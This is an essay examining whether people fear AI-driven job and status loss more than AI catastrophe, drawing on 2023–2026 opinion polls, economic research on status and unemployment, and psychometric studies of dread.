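# Why people may weigh losing status to AI above AI catastrophe

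## What is being compared when people weigh status against catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cost an accountant her job, make a whole profession less respected or, in the worst case researchers discuss, kill everyone. People do not seem to fear these harms in order of size. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, they fear losing their jobs to AI more than being killed by it.

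People may worry more about losing their jobs to AI than about an AI catastrophe because most of them live on what they earn. Another possible explanation is status, a person's place in the eyes of others. A job provides rank and respect as well as a wage, and people may feel a threat to these more strongly than a remote disaster. Political scientists use loss of status to explain why some workers hurt by automation turn to populist parties, but we don't yet know whether it also explains how people rank the dangers of AI. This is hard to test because "losing your job to AI" combines several losses, and "caring more" about one harm than another can mean at least five things.

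### Four harms

Job displacement means losing paid work, or facing the prospect of it, because machines do the work. Official statistics define it more broadly and count job losses whether or not machines caused them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), the US government's count, covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished the position. Between January 2023 and December 2025, this happened to 3.3 million Americans who had held their jobs for at least three years. About two thirds of them (66.1%) had work again by January 2026. Job loss therefore does not always bring lasting income loss, but even among those who went from one full-time job to another, only about 49% earned as much as before or more.

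Status is the standing of a person or group in the eyes of others. The review *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015) defines it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone, and distinguishes it from power, financial success and belonging. Status is also relative, so the people in a firm can't all gain it over one another at once, though they can all get a raise. A status threat is the perception that one's own standing, or that of one's group, is about to fall, whether or not it does.

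Irrelevance means no longer being needed by others, whatever one's income or rank. A retired surgeon may keep a good pension and her town's respect even though nobody needs her anymore.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills very many people or permanently removes human control, with extinction as the extreme case. One route to such an event is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes such scenarios as having "no clear path to regaining control". It classes them as malfunctions and classes effects on the labour market as systemic risks.

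The word "catastrophic" can describe harms of very different sizes. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), it covers consequences that are widespread, severe and difficult to reverse. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a much lower threshold of a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. A bad factory explosion would meet that threshold. Extinction would kill more than 150 million times as many people as it requires. A survey respondent who hears "AI catastrophe" might be picturing an event of either size.

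### Four cases that pull the harms apart

In ordinary life these harms tend to arrive together. The cases below are artificial, and each changes as little as possible.

| Case | Pay | Paid work | Standing relative to others | Being needed | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A worker keeps the salary, but the occupation loses its prestige | Same | Same | Falls | Much the same | Safe |
| B. Everyone's income falls equally | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Safe |
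| C. Everyone lives comfortably, but nobody needs anyone's work | Secure | Gone | No general fall | Gone | Safe |
| D. Life goes on as before, with a 5% chance of extinction within 20 years | Same | Same | Same | Same | At risk |

Some workers already think about something like Case A. In interviews for *AI in the Workplace* (2026), one participant expected the "aura about doctors" to fade once AI suggests medications. Another thought that respect for doctors would become more genuine once the illusion was gone. All eight service workers in the study expected their own standing to rise because people would know that they could work with AI. These samples are too small to show how common such views are, but the participants clearly had something other than pay in mind. Questionnaires can also distinguish status from other concerns. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors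 of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees and measured the threat to status and position separately from threats to skills, to control over one's tasks and to the content of the work.

In Case B, suppose that AI causes enough economic turmoil to cut every income in a country by a tenth. Everybody is poorer, but the dentist still outranks the dental assistant. Someone who cared only about status would fear A but not B, while someone who cared only about money would fear only B.

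For Case C it helps to have a model of what a job is worth. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, splits the value of a job into pay and a non-monetary part. The non-monetary part, N, is a weighted sum of the meaning a person finds in the work itself, the community at the workplace and the status that the job brings. Different people put different weights on each. Life without the job has its own N, since people also find meaning, company and standing elsewhere. The smallest guaranteed income T for which someone would willingly stop working is then

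T = M + (N₁ − N₀) / α

where M is current pay, N₁ and N₀ are the non-monetary values of life with and without the job, and α, the value of an extra unit of money, converts the difference into cash. If a worker earns $40,000 and would miss $8,000 worth of meaning, company and standing, T is $48,000. For a person who works only for the money the second term is zero, and replacing the salary settles the matter. For the other worker, replacing the whole salary still leaves a loss of $8,000.

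Only part of that remaining loss is status, and in Case C the status part may be close to nothing. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, used German panel data to follow unemployed people into retirement. While unemployed, they were less satisfied with life than people in work. They became substantially more satisfied when they retired, although they still had no job. The three economists attribute this to a change of norm, since society expects able-bodied people of working age to have jobs but does not expect this of pensioners. If they are right, much of the pain of unemployment comes from falling short of a standard that other people meet. In Case C other people do not meet it either, so the loss that remains may be mostly irrelevance.

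Nobody has lived in Case C, and the closest real examples give mixed evidence about it. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of American and Swedish lottery winners, 85% to 89% of whom kept working. It also reports that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, though those forced to retire fare worse. But both groups live in a society that still needs workers, and most of them could choose whether to keep working.

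In Case D nobody loses pay, work or rank. If the risk is the same every year, a 5% chance of extinction over 20 years is about 0.26% a year, or roughly one in 390, and daily life looks the same despite it. In a world of eight billion people, the 5% chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Concern for status gives no reason to worry about this, because extinction leaves nobody above anybody else. Any worry about Case D must come from something else, such as fear for one's own life or one's children.

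### Five things "weighing" can mean

Suppose a pollster reports that people weigh job displacement above catastrophe. That could be a finding about any of the following:

- worry, meaning how concerned people say they are about each harm when someone asks about it;
- perceived likelihood, meaning how probable they think each harm is;
- forced choice, meaning which harm they pick when they may pick only one;
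- government priority, meaning which harm they want the government to work on;
- the vote, meaning which harm, if any, decides whom they support.

The last of these depends on issue salience, which is how important a matter is to a person compared with all other public matters, including those unrelated to AI.

An invented example shows how far answers to the five questions can diverge. Ruth is a 45-year-old bookkeeper. Asked about each harm in turn, she rates her worry about extinction at nine out of ten, because the thought horrifies her, and her worry about losing her job at seven. She puts the chance of losing her job to AI within ten years at 60% and the chance of extinction at 2%. If she could prevent only one, she would choose extinction. But she wants the government to work on jobs, since she can imagine a retraining scheme and has no idea what a minister could do about a rogue machine.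 At the election, she votes on the issue of rents. A pollster could truthfully report that Ruth puts catastrophe first, that she puts jobs first, or that AI does not matter to her. What bothers her most about the new software is that her clients have stopped asking for her opinion, and none of the five questions would reveal that.

Researchers have often blurred such differences. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and noted that the literature often uses "perception", "attitude" and "opinion" interchangeably, although they mean different things. Some newer work is more careful. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard and asked separately how large people thought the risk was and how high a priority reducing it should be.

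The wording of a survey question can reverse how people rank two problems. In September 2009, when the American economy was in serious trouble, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly assigned 906 members of a national panel to one of four questions. Of those asked to name the most important problem facing the country today, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. Of those asked which future problem would be the most serious for the whole world "if nothing is done to stop it", 10% named the economy and 25% named the environment. The researchers included the final clause to capture problems that people consider serious but expect society to solve. AI catastrophe could easily be such a problem, and a question about today's problems would then not capture it.

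The vote is the hardest of the five to measure. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separates the importance of an issue from the degree to which it is a problem. Importance is the weight voters give to the gap between their own position and a candidate's on that issue. An issue is a problem to the extent that people are not getting what they want, so someone who cares a great deal about peace may never name it as a problem in peacetime. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not help much. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the two questions and got strikingly similar answers. Voters may also not know their own weights. The working paper *Issue Importance* expresses doubt that stated importance has much to do with how people vote, because much of the decision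 happens outside awareness.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The idea that people weigh losing status to AI above AI catastrophe contains two claims. The first is that people weigh job-related harms above catastrophe. The second is that they do so because of status and not only income. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

Claim one would gain support if people answered the same kind of question about both harms, over the same period, and put the job-related harm first in more than one of the five senses. Asking about jobs "in the next five years" and extinction "some day" is not a fair comparison. If the order changes with the wording, as Yeager and colleagues found, or if people choose catastrophe whenever they have to pick one harm, claim one is doubtful, or at least should be limited to the senses in which it holds.

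Claim two needs a different kind of evidence, because fear of losing a job could equally reflect worry about income. Better evidence would be a strong reaction to Case A together with a mild one to Case B, or a fear of displacement that persisted despite a credible guarantee of full income. Even that would not be enough, because concern for status must also predict how far people put job-related harms above catastrophe, not just how much they worry about work. An anxious person may score high on everything. The claim would fail if the gap between the two concerns closed once incomes were safe, or if people minded losing purpose or company and cared little about rank.

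Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and the results give some reason for caution about claim two. Of the workers Jacobs could classify, 17% valued their job chiefly for status, compared with 33% for the work itself, 26% for pay and benefits and 23% for community. The status-driven workers also asked for the least to quit, a median guaranteed income of 60% of salary, compared with 70% for those who worked mainly for pay. Jacobs suggests that a secure income would free them to look for status elsewhere, and 55% of them said they would go on to something like a new job or a business of their own. This is probably weaker evidence against claim two than it looks, because leaving by choice is very different from watching a machine take over one's trade, and a single question about "social status or recognition from others" will miss people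 who would rather not admit to wanting either.

Four explanations other than status could account for the same ranking. People may think catastrophe too unlikely to give it much weight, however horrifying it would be. They may expect it to be decades away and worry first about what could happen next year. They may feel helpless about extinction but see some way to prepare for losing a job. Or they may fear losing a job because they need the money.

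The last is the easiest to mistake for status, because people who lose a job usually lose both. Researchers on unemployment have argued about the two for decades. As Chan and colleagues recount, the psychologist Marie Jahoda traced the distress of unemployment mainly to the loss of five unintended benefits of work, including status and identity. Her critic David Fryer traced it mainly to lack of money, which leaves people unable to plan or act. When Creed and Macintyre later compared the two theories among unemployed Australians, financial strain was the largest predictor of wellbeing, but status, a structured day and a sense of shared purpose also predicted it. This result is consistent with claim two, which allows for income, but it suggests that money matters more than status.

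## What surveys find when people rank the harms of AI

Since 2023, pollsters have often asked about AI and jobs, and about AI and human extinction, but seldom in the same poll. Comparisons therefore use one firm's figure for jobs and another's for extinction, even though the firms questioned different people, set different time limits, or asked for a forecast about one harm and a feeling about the other. Checking whether people weigh job-related harms above catastrophe is therefore harder than the number of polls suggests. Most of the usable figures are also American.

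### Jobs in general and one's own job

Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes the Claude models, commissioned the largest recent survey. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them personally and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. Job loss also ranked first in every state and among both Republicans (62%) and Democrats (67%).

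Anthropic counted everyone who chose any of the top four points on the scale as worried, so the 64% includes people who are mildly uneasy about AI as well as people who lose sleep over it. It is also unclear whose jobs people had in mind, since a retired teacher could mark job loss out of concern for her grandchildren.

Other pollsters ask separately about jobs in the country and people's own jobs, and get very different answers. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. CBS News (2026) asked a similar question in May without a time limit, and 65% expected a decrease. But when the polling company Gallup asked workers about their own jobs, only 27% worried that technology could make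 their job obsolete (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026).

Most workers could be right to expect both that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that they will keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, for example, nine workers in ten would keep theirs. Pew also asked all adults what they expected, while Gallup asked workers whether they were worried. A 60-year-old electrician may well expect there to be fewer jobs in 2046 and have no reason to worry, since they will probably have retired by then.

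Some of these differences disappear when one pollster asks the same people about both. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. According to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*, only 30% of employed adults in the same poll were very or somewhat concerned about what AI could do to their own jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a similar contrast a year earlier. The contrast also extends beyond jobs. In an April 2026 Fox News poll described by Balara (2026), 42% of voters thought AI mostly hurts the national economy, but only 30% thought it mostly hurts their own personal lives.

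Much of the fear about jobs is therefore sociotropic, meaning that it concerns how the country or a group fares rather than oneself. This fits poorly with the idea that people fear AI as a blow to their own standing, since one would then expect more than three workers in ten to worry about their own job. But a group can lose standing too, and a bookkeeper might feel secure in her own position and still resent what is happening to bookkeepers. However, answers to a question about the number of jobs in the country also reflect sympathy for other people and unemotional forecasts.

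However, more workers now fear for their own jobs. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reported that 22% did in 2023, compared with between 13% and 17% in previous years. The latest figure is 27%, seven points higher than the year before. Pew also found that 73% of adults under 30 now expect fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

Differences in who worries about job loss give only a weak hint about status. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried than people who had not gone beyond high school. This could be because they have more standing to lose, because they usually have more income to lose, or because, as Anthropic points out, their work overlaps more with what AI can do. Experience with AI seems to matter more than education, as 54% of those who used it at work every day were worried, compared with 70%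 of those who didn't use it at all.

### Human survival

Taken on their own, the figures for catastrophe can be just as high. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. A person can agree with this without thinking the threat is immediate or likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could honestly be very concerned about it.

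A poll for the news organisation Politico asked instead how large the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Of those adults, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

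The 17% is hard to interpret because some of these respondents may have meant that humanity is almost certainly doomed, and others only that a risk almost certainly exists. The answers about policy are a reason for some caution about the larger figure too. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, so at least 15% of all respondents saw a moderate or greater risk that AI could destroy humanity but did not choose a pause. They may have preferred a milder remedy, thought that a pause would never work, or not taken "moderate" very seriously.

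CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This covers harms far less severe than extinction, such as an AI agent emptying somebody's bank account.

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two sources of harm to humanity concerned them more. Humans using AI to do harm was the choice of 52%, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Both could end in catastrophe. A terrorist might use AI to design a virus that kills millions, for example, without anyone losing control of the AI. Polls that cover only AI "going rogue" therefore measure just part of the fear of catastrophe, apparently the smaller part.

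YouGov has the best series on change over time. In its *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI…* (2023), a survey of 20,810 American adults that April, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov repeated the question that November, the figure was 43%. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers in 2023, but concern among liberals has since risen from 42% to 61%, while among conservatives it has gone from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

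Only liberals have moved, perhaps because conservatives are following President Trump, who has dismissed warnings about existential risk, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation. The divide also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of ten points compared with YouGov's 17. The two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain". In October 2025, Travis M. surveyed Americans about 16 AI concerns for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, and found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. All the demographic and other predictors together explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people.

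### What changed in September 2026

Many of the September polls followed several unusual warnings. Landymore reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the proposal.

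The warnings may partly explain why 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival a couple of weeks later. But a single poll cannot show that concern rose, because that requires asking the same question before and after the warnings. The few questions repeated in this way had mixed results.

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that this was 11 points higher than in April 2025. In September, after the warnings, the share was 53%, so the rise came before the warnings and did not continue after them.

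Answers to other repeated questions also became more negative before September. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less positive after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. Gallup published its figure on obsolete jobs on 15 September, only days after Amodei's essay, so most of the interviews probably took place before the essay appeared. Answers to Pew's broadest question changed much earlier. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026.

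YouGov's polls point to a rise in concern about AI in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a poll of 18–21 September for *The Economist*, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If both YouGov and Quinnipiac are right, the warnings may have changed how people see the dangers of AI in general without changing what they expect in their own lives, perhaps because the warnings were about the fate of humanity and not people's daily work. This is still a guess, because YouGov's clearest evidence on extinction compares 2026 with 2023, and much of the change among liberals could have happened at any time in between.

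### Both harms on the same scale

Anthropic's list of 20 harms included both job loss and AI "going rogue", so the two can be compared directly. Anthropic notes that people cited AI going rogue less often than criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*, which reproduces the company's chart, gives the figure as 27%, the lowest of all the harms shown. Job loss was 37 points higher among the same people on the same scale. No other recent poll supports the first half of the hypothesis so well.

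But people also ranked misinformation, surveillance and crime above catastrophe. A March 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general found the same pattern. 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% on personal privacy, 79% on children's development and 76% on government surveillance.

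Status doesn't easily explain why privacy is twice as common a concern as extinction, since nobody drops in rank when a company leaks everybody's medical records. Extinction seems to rank below almost any harm people can picture happening soon, whether or not that harm affects their status. Anthropic describes the most common fears as near-term and concrete, and notes that each has a precedent in some older technology. Status could still help explain why job loss leads the near-term harms, but even that lead is uncertain. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters thought AI mostly hurts privacy and 56% thought it mostly hurts job creation.

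Anthropic's survey design also understates fear of catastrophe by splitting it across several items. Someone who fears that AI will kill a great many people could mark terrorism, AI going rogue, or perhaps criminal use. The share who marked at least one of these would be above 27%, but it's impossible to tell how far above without knowing how many people marked more than one.

The order reverses when the question is about one's own job. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports on a late-2024 survey of 1,110 American adults, in which 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In the same survey, 72% were not concerned that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, which leaves at most 28% who were. Retired people have no job to lose, so the figure for workers alone may be higher. But two Quinnipiac polls from 2026 suggest the same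 order. In March, 30% of workers were very or somewhat concerned about their own job, and in September, 73% of all adults were very or somewhat concerned about human survival. Even if concern about one's own job had doubled in those six months, it would still have been lower.

In one poll, people gave similar importance to government action on each of the two harms. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the poll, which surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. It was run by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on both.

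When people rate each goal separately, they can call everything important, and a tie then means little. Here, though, people seem to have been more selective, rating some goals lower than the two that tied. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that only about half rated technological innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competition with China.

Both goals are vague, though. "Human control" might mean preventing a machine takeover or having a doctor sign off on software's recommendations. "Protecting workers" might mean retraining, higher unemployment benefits or a ban on automation. A poll by The Argument, an American magazine, found that for most industries voters opposed such a ban. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing.

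Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed for its story on the poll, had both fears. He said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and he could already picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everyone, and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI was going. A pollster who asked for his top concern would record jobs, but he may give that answer more because he can picture the trucks than because he thinks extinction matters less.

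| Poll | What people rated | Job-related harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Any worry, from a list of 20 harms | 64% (job loss) | 27% (rogue AI) |
| MarketingProfs, late 2024 | Very or somewhat concerned | At most 28% (own job or hours) | 36% (end of the human race) |
| Quinnipiac University, March and September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned | 30% of workers (own job) | 73% (human survival) |
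| AP-NORC, as reported by Labow, September 2026 | Extremely or very important for the government | About 80% (protecting workers) | About 80% (human control) |

The surveys partly support the first half of the hypothesis, which requires job-related harms to come first in more than one sense of "weighing". Job losses in general come first when people are asked what worries them, but losing one's own job does not. There is a tie when people are asked what government should prioritize. Job losses probably come first on likelihood, since 71% expect fewer jobs while 37% call the risk to humanity significant or almost certain. However, Pew asked about the next 20 years, and the Politico figures have no time limit. None of these polls made people choose between losing jobs and losing control of AI. How people vote is a separate matter, because voters also weigh AI against issues such as rents and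 wars.

### How the wording changes the order

Some of the disagreement between these polls comes from how they count answers rather than from differences in opinion. Suppose 100 people rate their worry about job loss and extinction from one to five. Sixty of them give job loss a four and extinction a three. The other 40 give job loss a one and extinction a five. A pollster who counts everyone at three or above as "concerned" will report that 100% are concerned about extinction and 60% about job loss. A pollster who asks the same people which harm concerns them most will report that 60% choose job loss and 40% choose extinction.

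In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI systems threatening human survival. But when asked to choose between autonomous agents and humans misusing AI, only a third picked autonomous agents. The 73% measures how widespread the fear is, which is different from how many people put it first.

Asking people to choose harms from a list may also lower the figures for every harm on it. In Anthropic's survey, people had to pick a harm from a list of 20 before rating it, and they could easily skip one that seemed far-fetched. YouGov's question on extinction required each person to consider the possibility and respond. This may partly explain why 43% were concerned about extinction in YouGov's November 2023 poll, while only 27% were worried about rogue AI in Anthropic's poll two years later. Extinction and rogue AI are also different harms, so the list may not account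 for the whole gap.

An open question avoids the problem of what to put on the list, but it favours whatever comes to mind first. Anthropic also conducted in-depth interviews with 81,000 Claude users, who could raise their own fears. Job loss and cognitive dependency were again among the top fears, so the prominence of jobs is probably not just a product of the list. However, Claude users are hardly typical of the public, and the interviews reveal little about what people think of extinction if they never brought it up. Some may have thought it absurd, and others too obvious or too unpleasant to mention.

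People seem more likely to say they are concerned about human extinction when a survey names AI as the cause. AI is a technology, so anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that a technology will, and the broader question should draw at least as many people. Yet 41% were concerned about "a technology" in March 2026, compared with 46% and 43% who were concerned about AI in 2023, and 44% of conservatives in YouGov's latest reading on AI. The surveys come from different dates, and concern may have dipped in between. People may also think of something specific, such as a film or last week's news, when asked about AI but not when asked about "a technology".

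Some older polls compared AI with other ways the world might end, but not with job loss. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. Of those asked, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 44% thought the same of AI, which ranked above only a global inability to have children and an alien invasion. The order changed somewhat when YouGov asked about concern instead of likelihood. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2025 poll in which people could pick up to three most likely causes, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. A person who thinks nuclear war is more likely than an AI catastrophe may still fear an AI catastrophe more than losing their job.

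In an older poll, from 2023, people ranked catastrophe first among their concerns about AI. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours regulation, commissioned the poll in the year when extinction first became a common topic in news about AI. The result is a reason to doubt that jobs have always come first, but it can't establish what people think in 2026.

### Britain, and the experts

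There is less evidence from Britain, but the mood there seems similar. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the September warnings, reports rising worry. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* identified privacy and trust as particular concerns, and noted that half of Britons still use AI every week. This fits the American polls in which privacy ranks above both jobs and extinction, but it doesn't particularly support the idea that loss of status is what people fear.

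YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life…* (10 September 2026) asked Britons whether that possibility was "realistic" or "unrealistic". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could call it realistic, because it could happen, or unrealistic, because it probably won't. The answers therefore don't measure likelihood in the usual sense. They don't measure worry either, so a "realistic" answer doesn't show that someone weighs extinction above losing their job.

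These polls come from Britain and the United States, two rich English-speaking countries. They don't show how people rank the harms in countries where fewer have office jobs, or where the state does much more or much less for the unemployed. That makes them a poor test of whether status or money drives the ranking, which should vary with how much of a person's standing depends on work if the cause is status, and with the safety net if it is money.

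Most experts don't rank catastrophe first, even though they have been issuing the warnings about it. In one survey of AI researchers, only 3% named extinction as their main worry. This appears to put them close to the public, or even below it. But the survey asked what concerned them most, so comparing the result with Quinnipiac's 73% would repeat the mistake in the example of the 100 people. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5%, think that appallingly high, and still name misinformation as her main worry because it is happening now.

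Researchers can ask experts more precise questions than they can ask the public. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did so in a Delphi study, where experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what others think. The top level of its severity scale, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence.

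The scale also counts global economic collapse, a total surveillance state and the collapse of democracy as catastrophic. If AI destroyed so many jobs that the global economy collapsed, the experts would have to give that the same rating as a million deaths. So an expert who rated economic harm as severe would not necessarily be putting livelihoods above lives. She might have had a much larger disaster in mind than the truck driver did.

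People who know more about AI do not consistently fear one harm more than the other either. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. Similarly, in the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, against 36% overall. But in Anthropic's survey in late 2025, people who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list. The surveys asked different questions, and the kind of person who uses AI often may also have changed, from early users who read about AI risk to people who like new gadgets.

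### No poll measures status

None of these polls included a question about standing, so they can't show whether people fear losing it. Gallup's question about obsolete jobs probably comes closest, but a worker who says yes may fear losing wages, losing her colleagues' respect or feeling that nobody needs her skills. "Job loss" on Anthropic's list combines the same fears, and "protecting workers" in the AP-NORC poll has the further problem that people may want it for the sake of others.

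Workplace researchers have measured status more directly. Reich and colleagues, as described earlier, measured the threat to status separately from threats to skills and control, and Jacobs asked people whether they valued their job for status or for something else. But neither project set out to compare status with catastrophe, and the researchers who do ask about extinction measure only jobs, not status.

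A simple survey experiment could close this gap. A pollster could randomly divide a large sample into three groups and ask everyone how worried they are about AI causing human extinction within ten years. The first group would also rate their worry about losing their job and income over the same period. The second would rate losing their job with their full income guaranteed, and the third would rate keeping both while people in their occupation lose respect. If people worried more about their own loss than about extinction only in the group that would lose income, money would be the better explanation. If they did so even in the group that would lose only respect, the status explanation would have its first direct support.

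## Dread, and why a dreaded risk need not come first

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some dangers frighten people much more than their death tolls would suggest. They attribute much of the difference to dread, which in risk research means a cluster of judgments that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. A takeover by rogue AI would be all of these. Losing a job to AI is usually involuntary but rarely fatal. Yet in Anthropic's survey, people cited job loss more than twice as often as rogue AI.

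### How psychologists map fear

Researchers call the usual method the psychometric paradigm. They ask people to rate a list of hazards on several scales, such as how new each hazard is or how far a person can control it. They then average the answers and look for scales that rise and fall together. For example, hazards rated as more involuntary also tend to be rated as less controllable. A statistical technique called factor analysis uses these overlaps to replace the scales with a few broader dimensions, and each hazard's scores on those dimensions give it a position on a map. Finally, the researchers check whether that position predicts how risky people think the hazard is and how strictly they want governments to regulate it.

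Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, vaccinations, motor vehicles and nuclear power. The members rated each on nine scales, and two dimensions accounted for about 80% of the variation. One, unknown risk, covered hazards that seemed new, slow to take effect and poorly understood. The other was mostly about severity, and researchers later named it dread. The members also estimated how many times safer each activity would have to be for its risk to be acceptable, and they wanted bigger improvements for activities they thought were riskier.

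Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) extended the map of perceived risks to 81 hazards. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people judged it and the more they wanted strict regulation. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the original 30 hazards and motor vehicles second. Experts put motor vehicles first and nuclear power twentieth, which is much closer to the order of actual deaths.

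The map has held up well. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The order of the 30 hazards by perceived risk had hardly changed, and nuclear power still scored higher than cars (64 against 50), although cars kill far more people.

But unlike in 1978, how risky people thought an activity was did not predict how much safer they wanted it to be. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, yet found that level of risk about acceptable. Some of the answers are odd, since one group apparently wanted skiing to be 12 times safer, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If the result is right, people can consider something very dangerous without wanting much done about it.

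### Two AI harms on nine scales

No study seems to have asked people to rate both AI catastrophe and AI job loss on all nine scales. In the table below, the figures for cars and nuclear power are average ratings from Fox-Glassman and Weber, on scales from 1 to 7. The entries for the two AI harms are guesses about what most people would answer.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Cars | Nuclear power | AI catastrophe | Job loss to AI |
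|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 3.0 | 5.1 | Involuntary | Mostly involuntary |
| Immediate to delayed death | 2.2 | 4.4 | Unclear | Hardly applies |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 2.1 | 3.6 | Unknown | Fairly well known |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.2 | 2.5 | Largely unknown | Partly known |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 4.4 | 2.2 | Uncontrollable | Partly controllable |
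| New to old | 5.7 | 3.7 | New | Old harm, new cause |
| Kills one at a time to many at once | 4.1 | 6.0 | Many at once | Hardly applies |
| Common to dreaded | 2.6 | 5.3 | Dreaded | Fairly common |
| Certainly not fatal to certainly fatal | 4.7 | 5.7 | Fatal | Not fatal |

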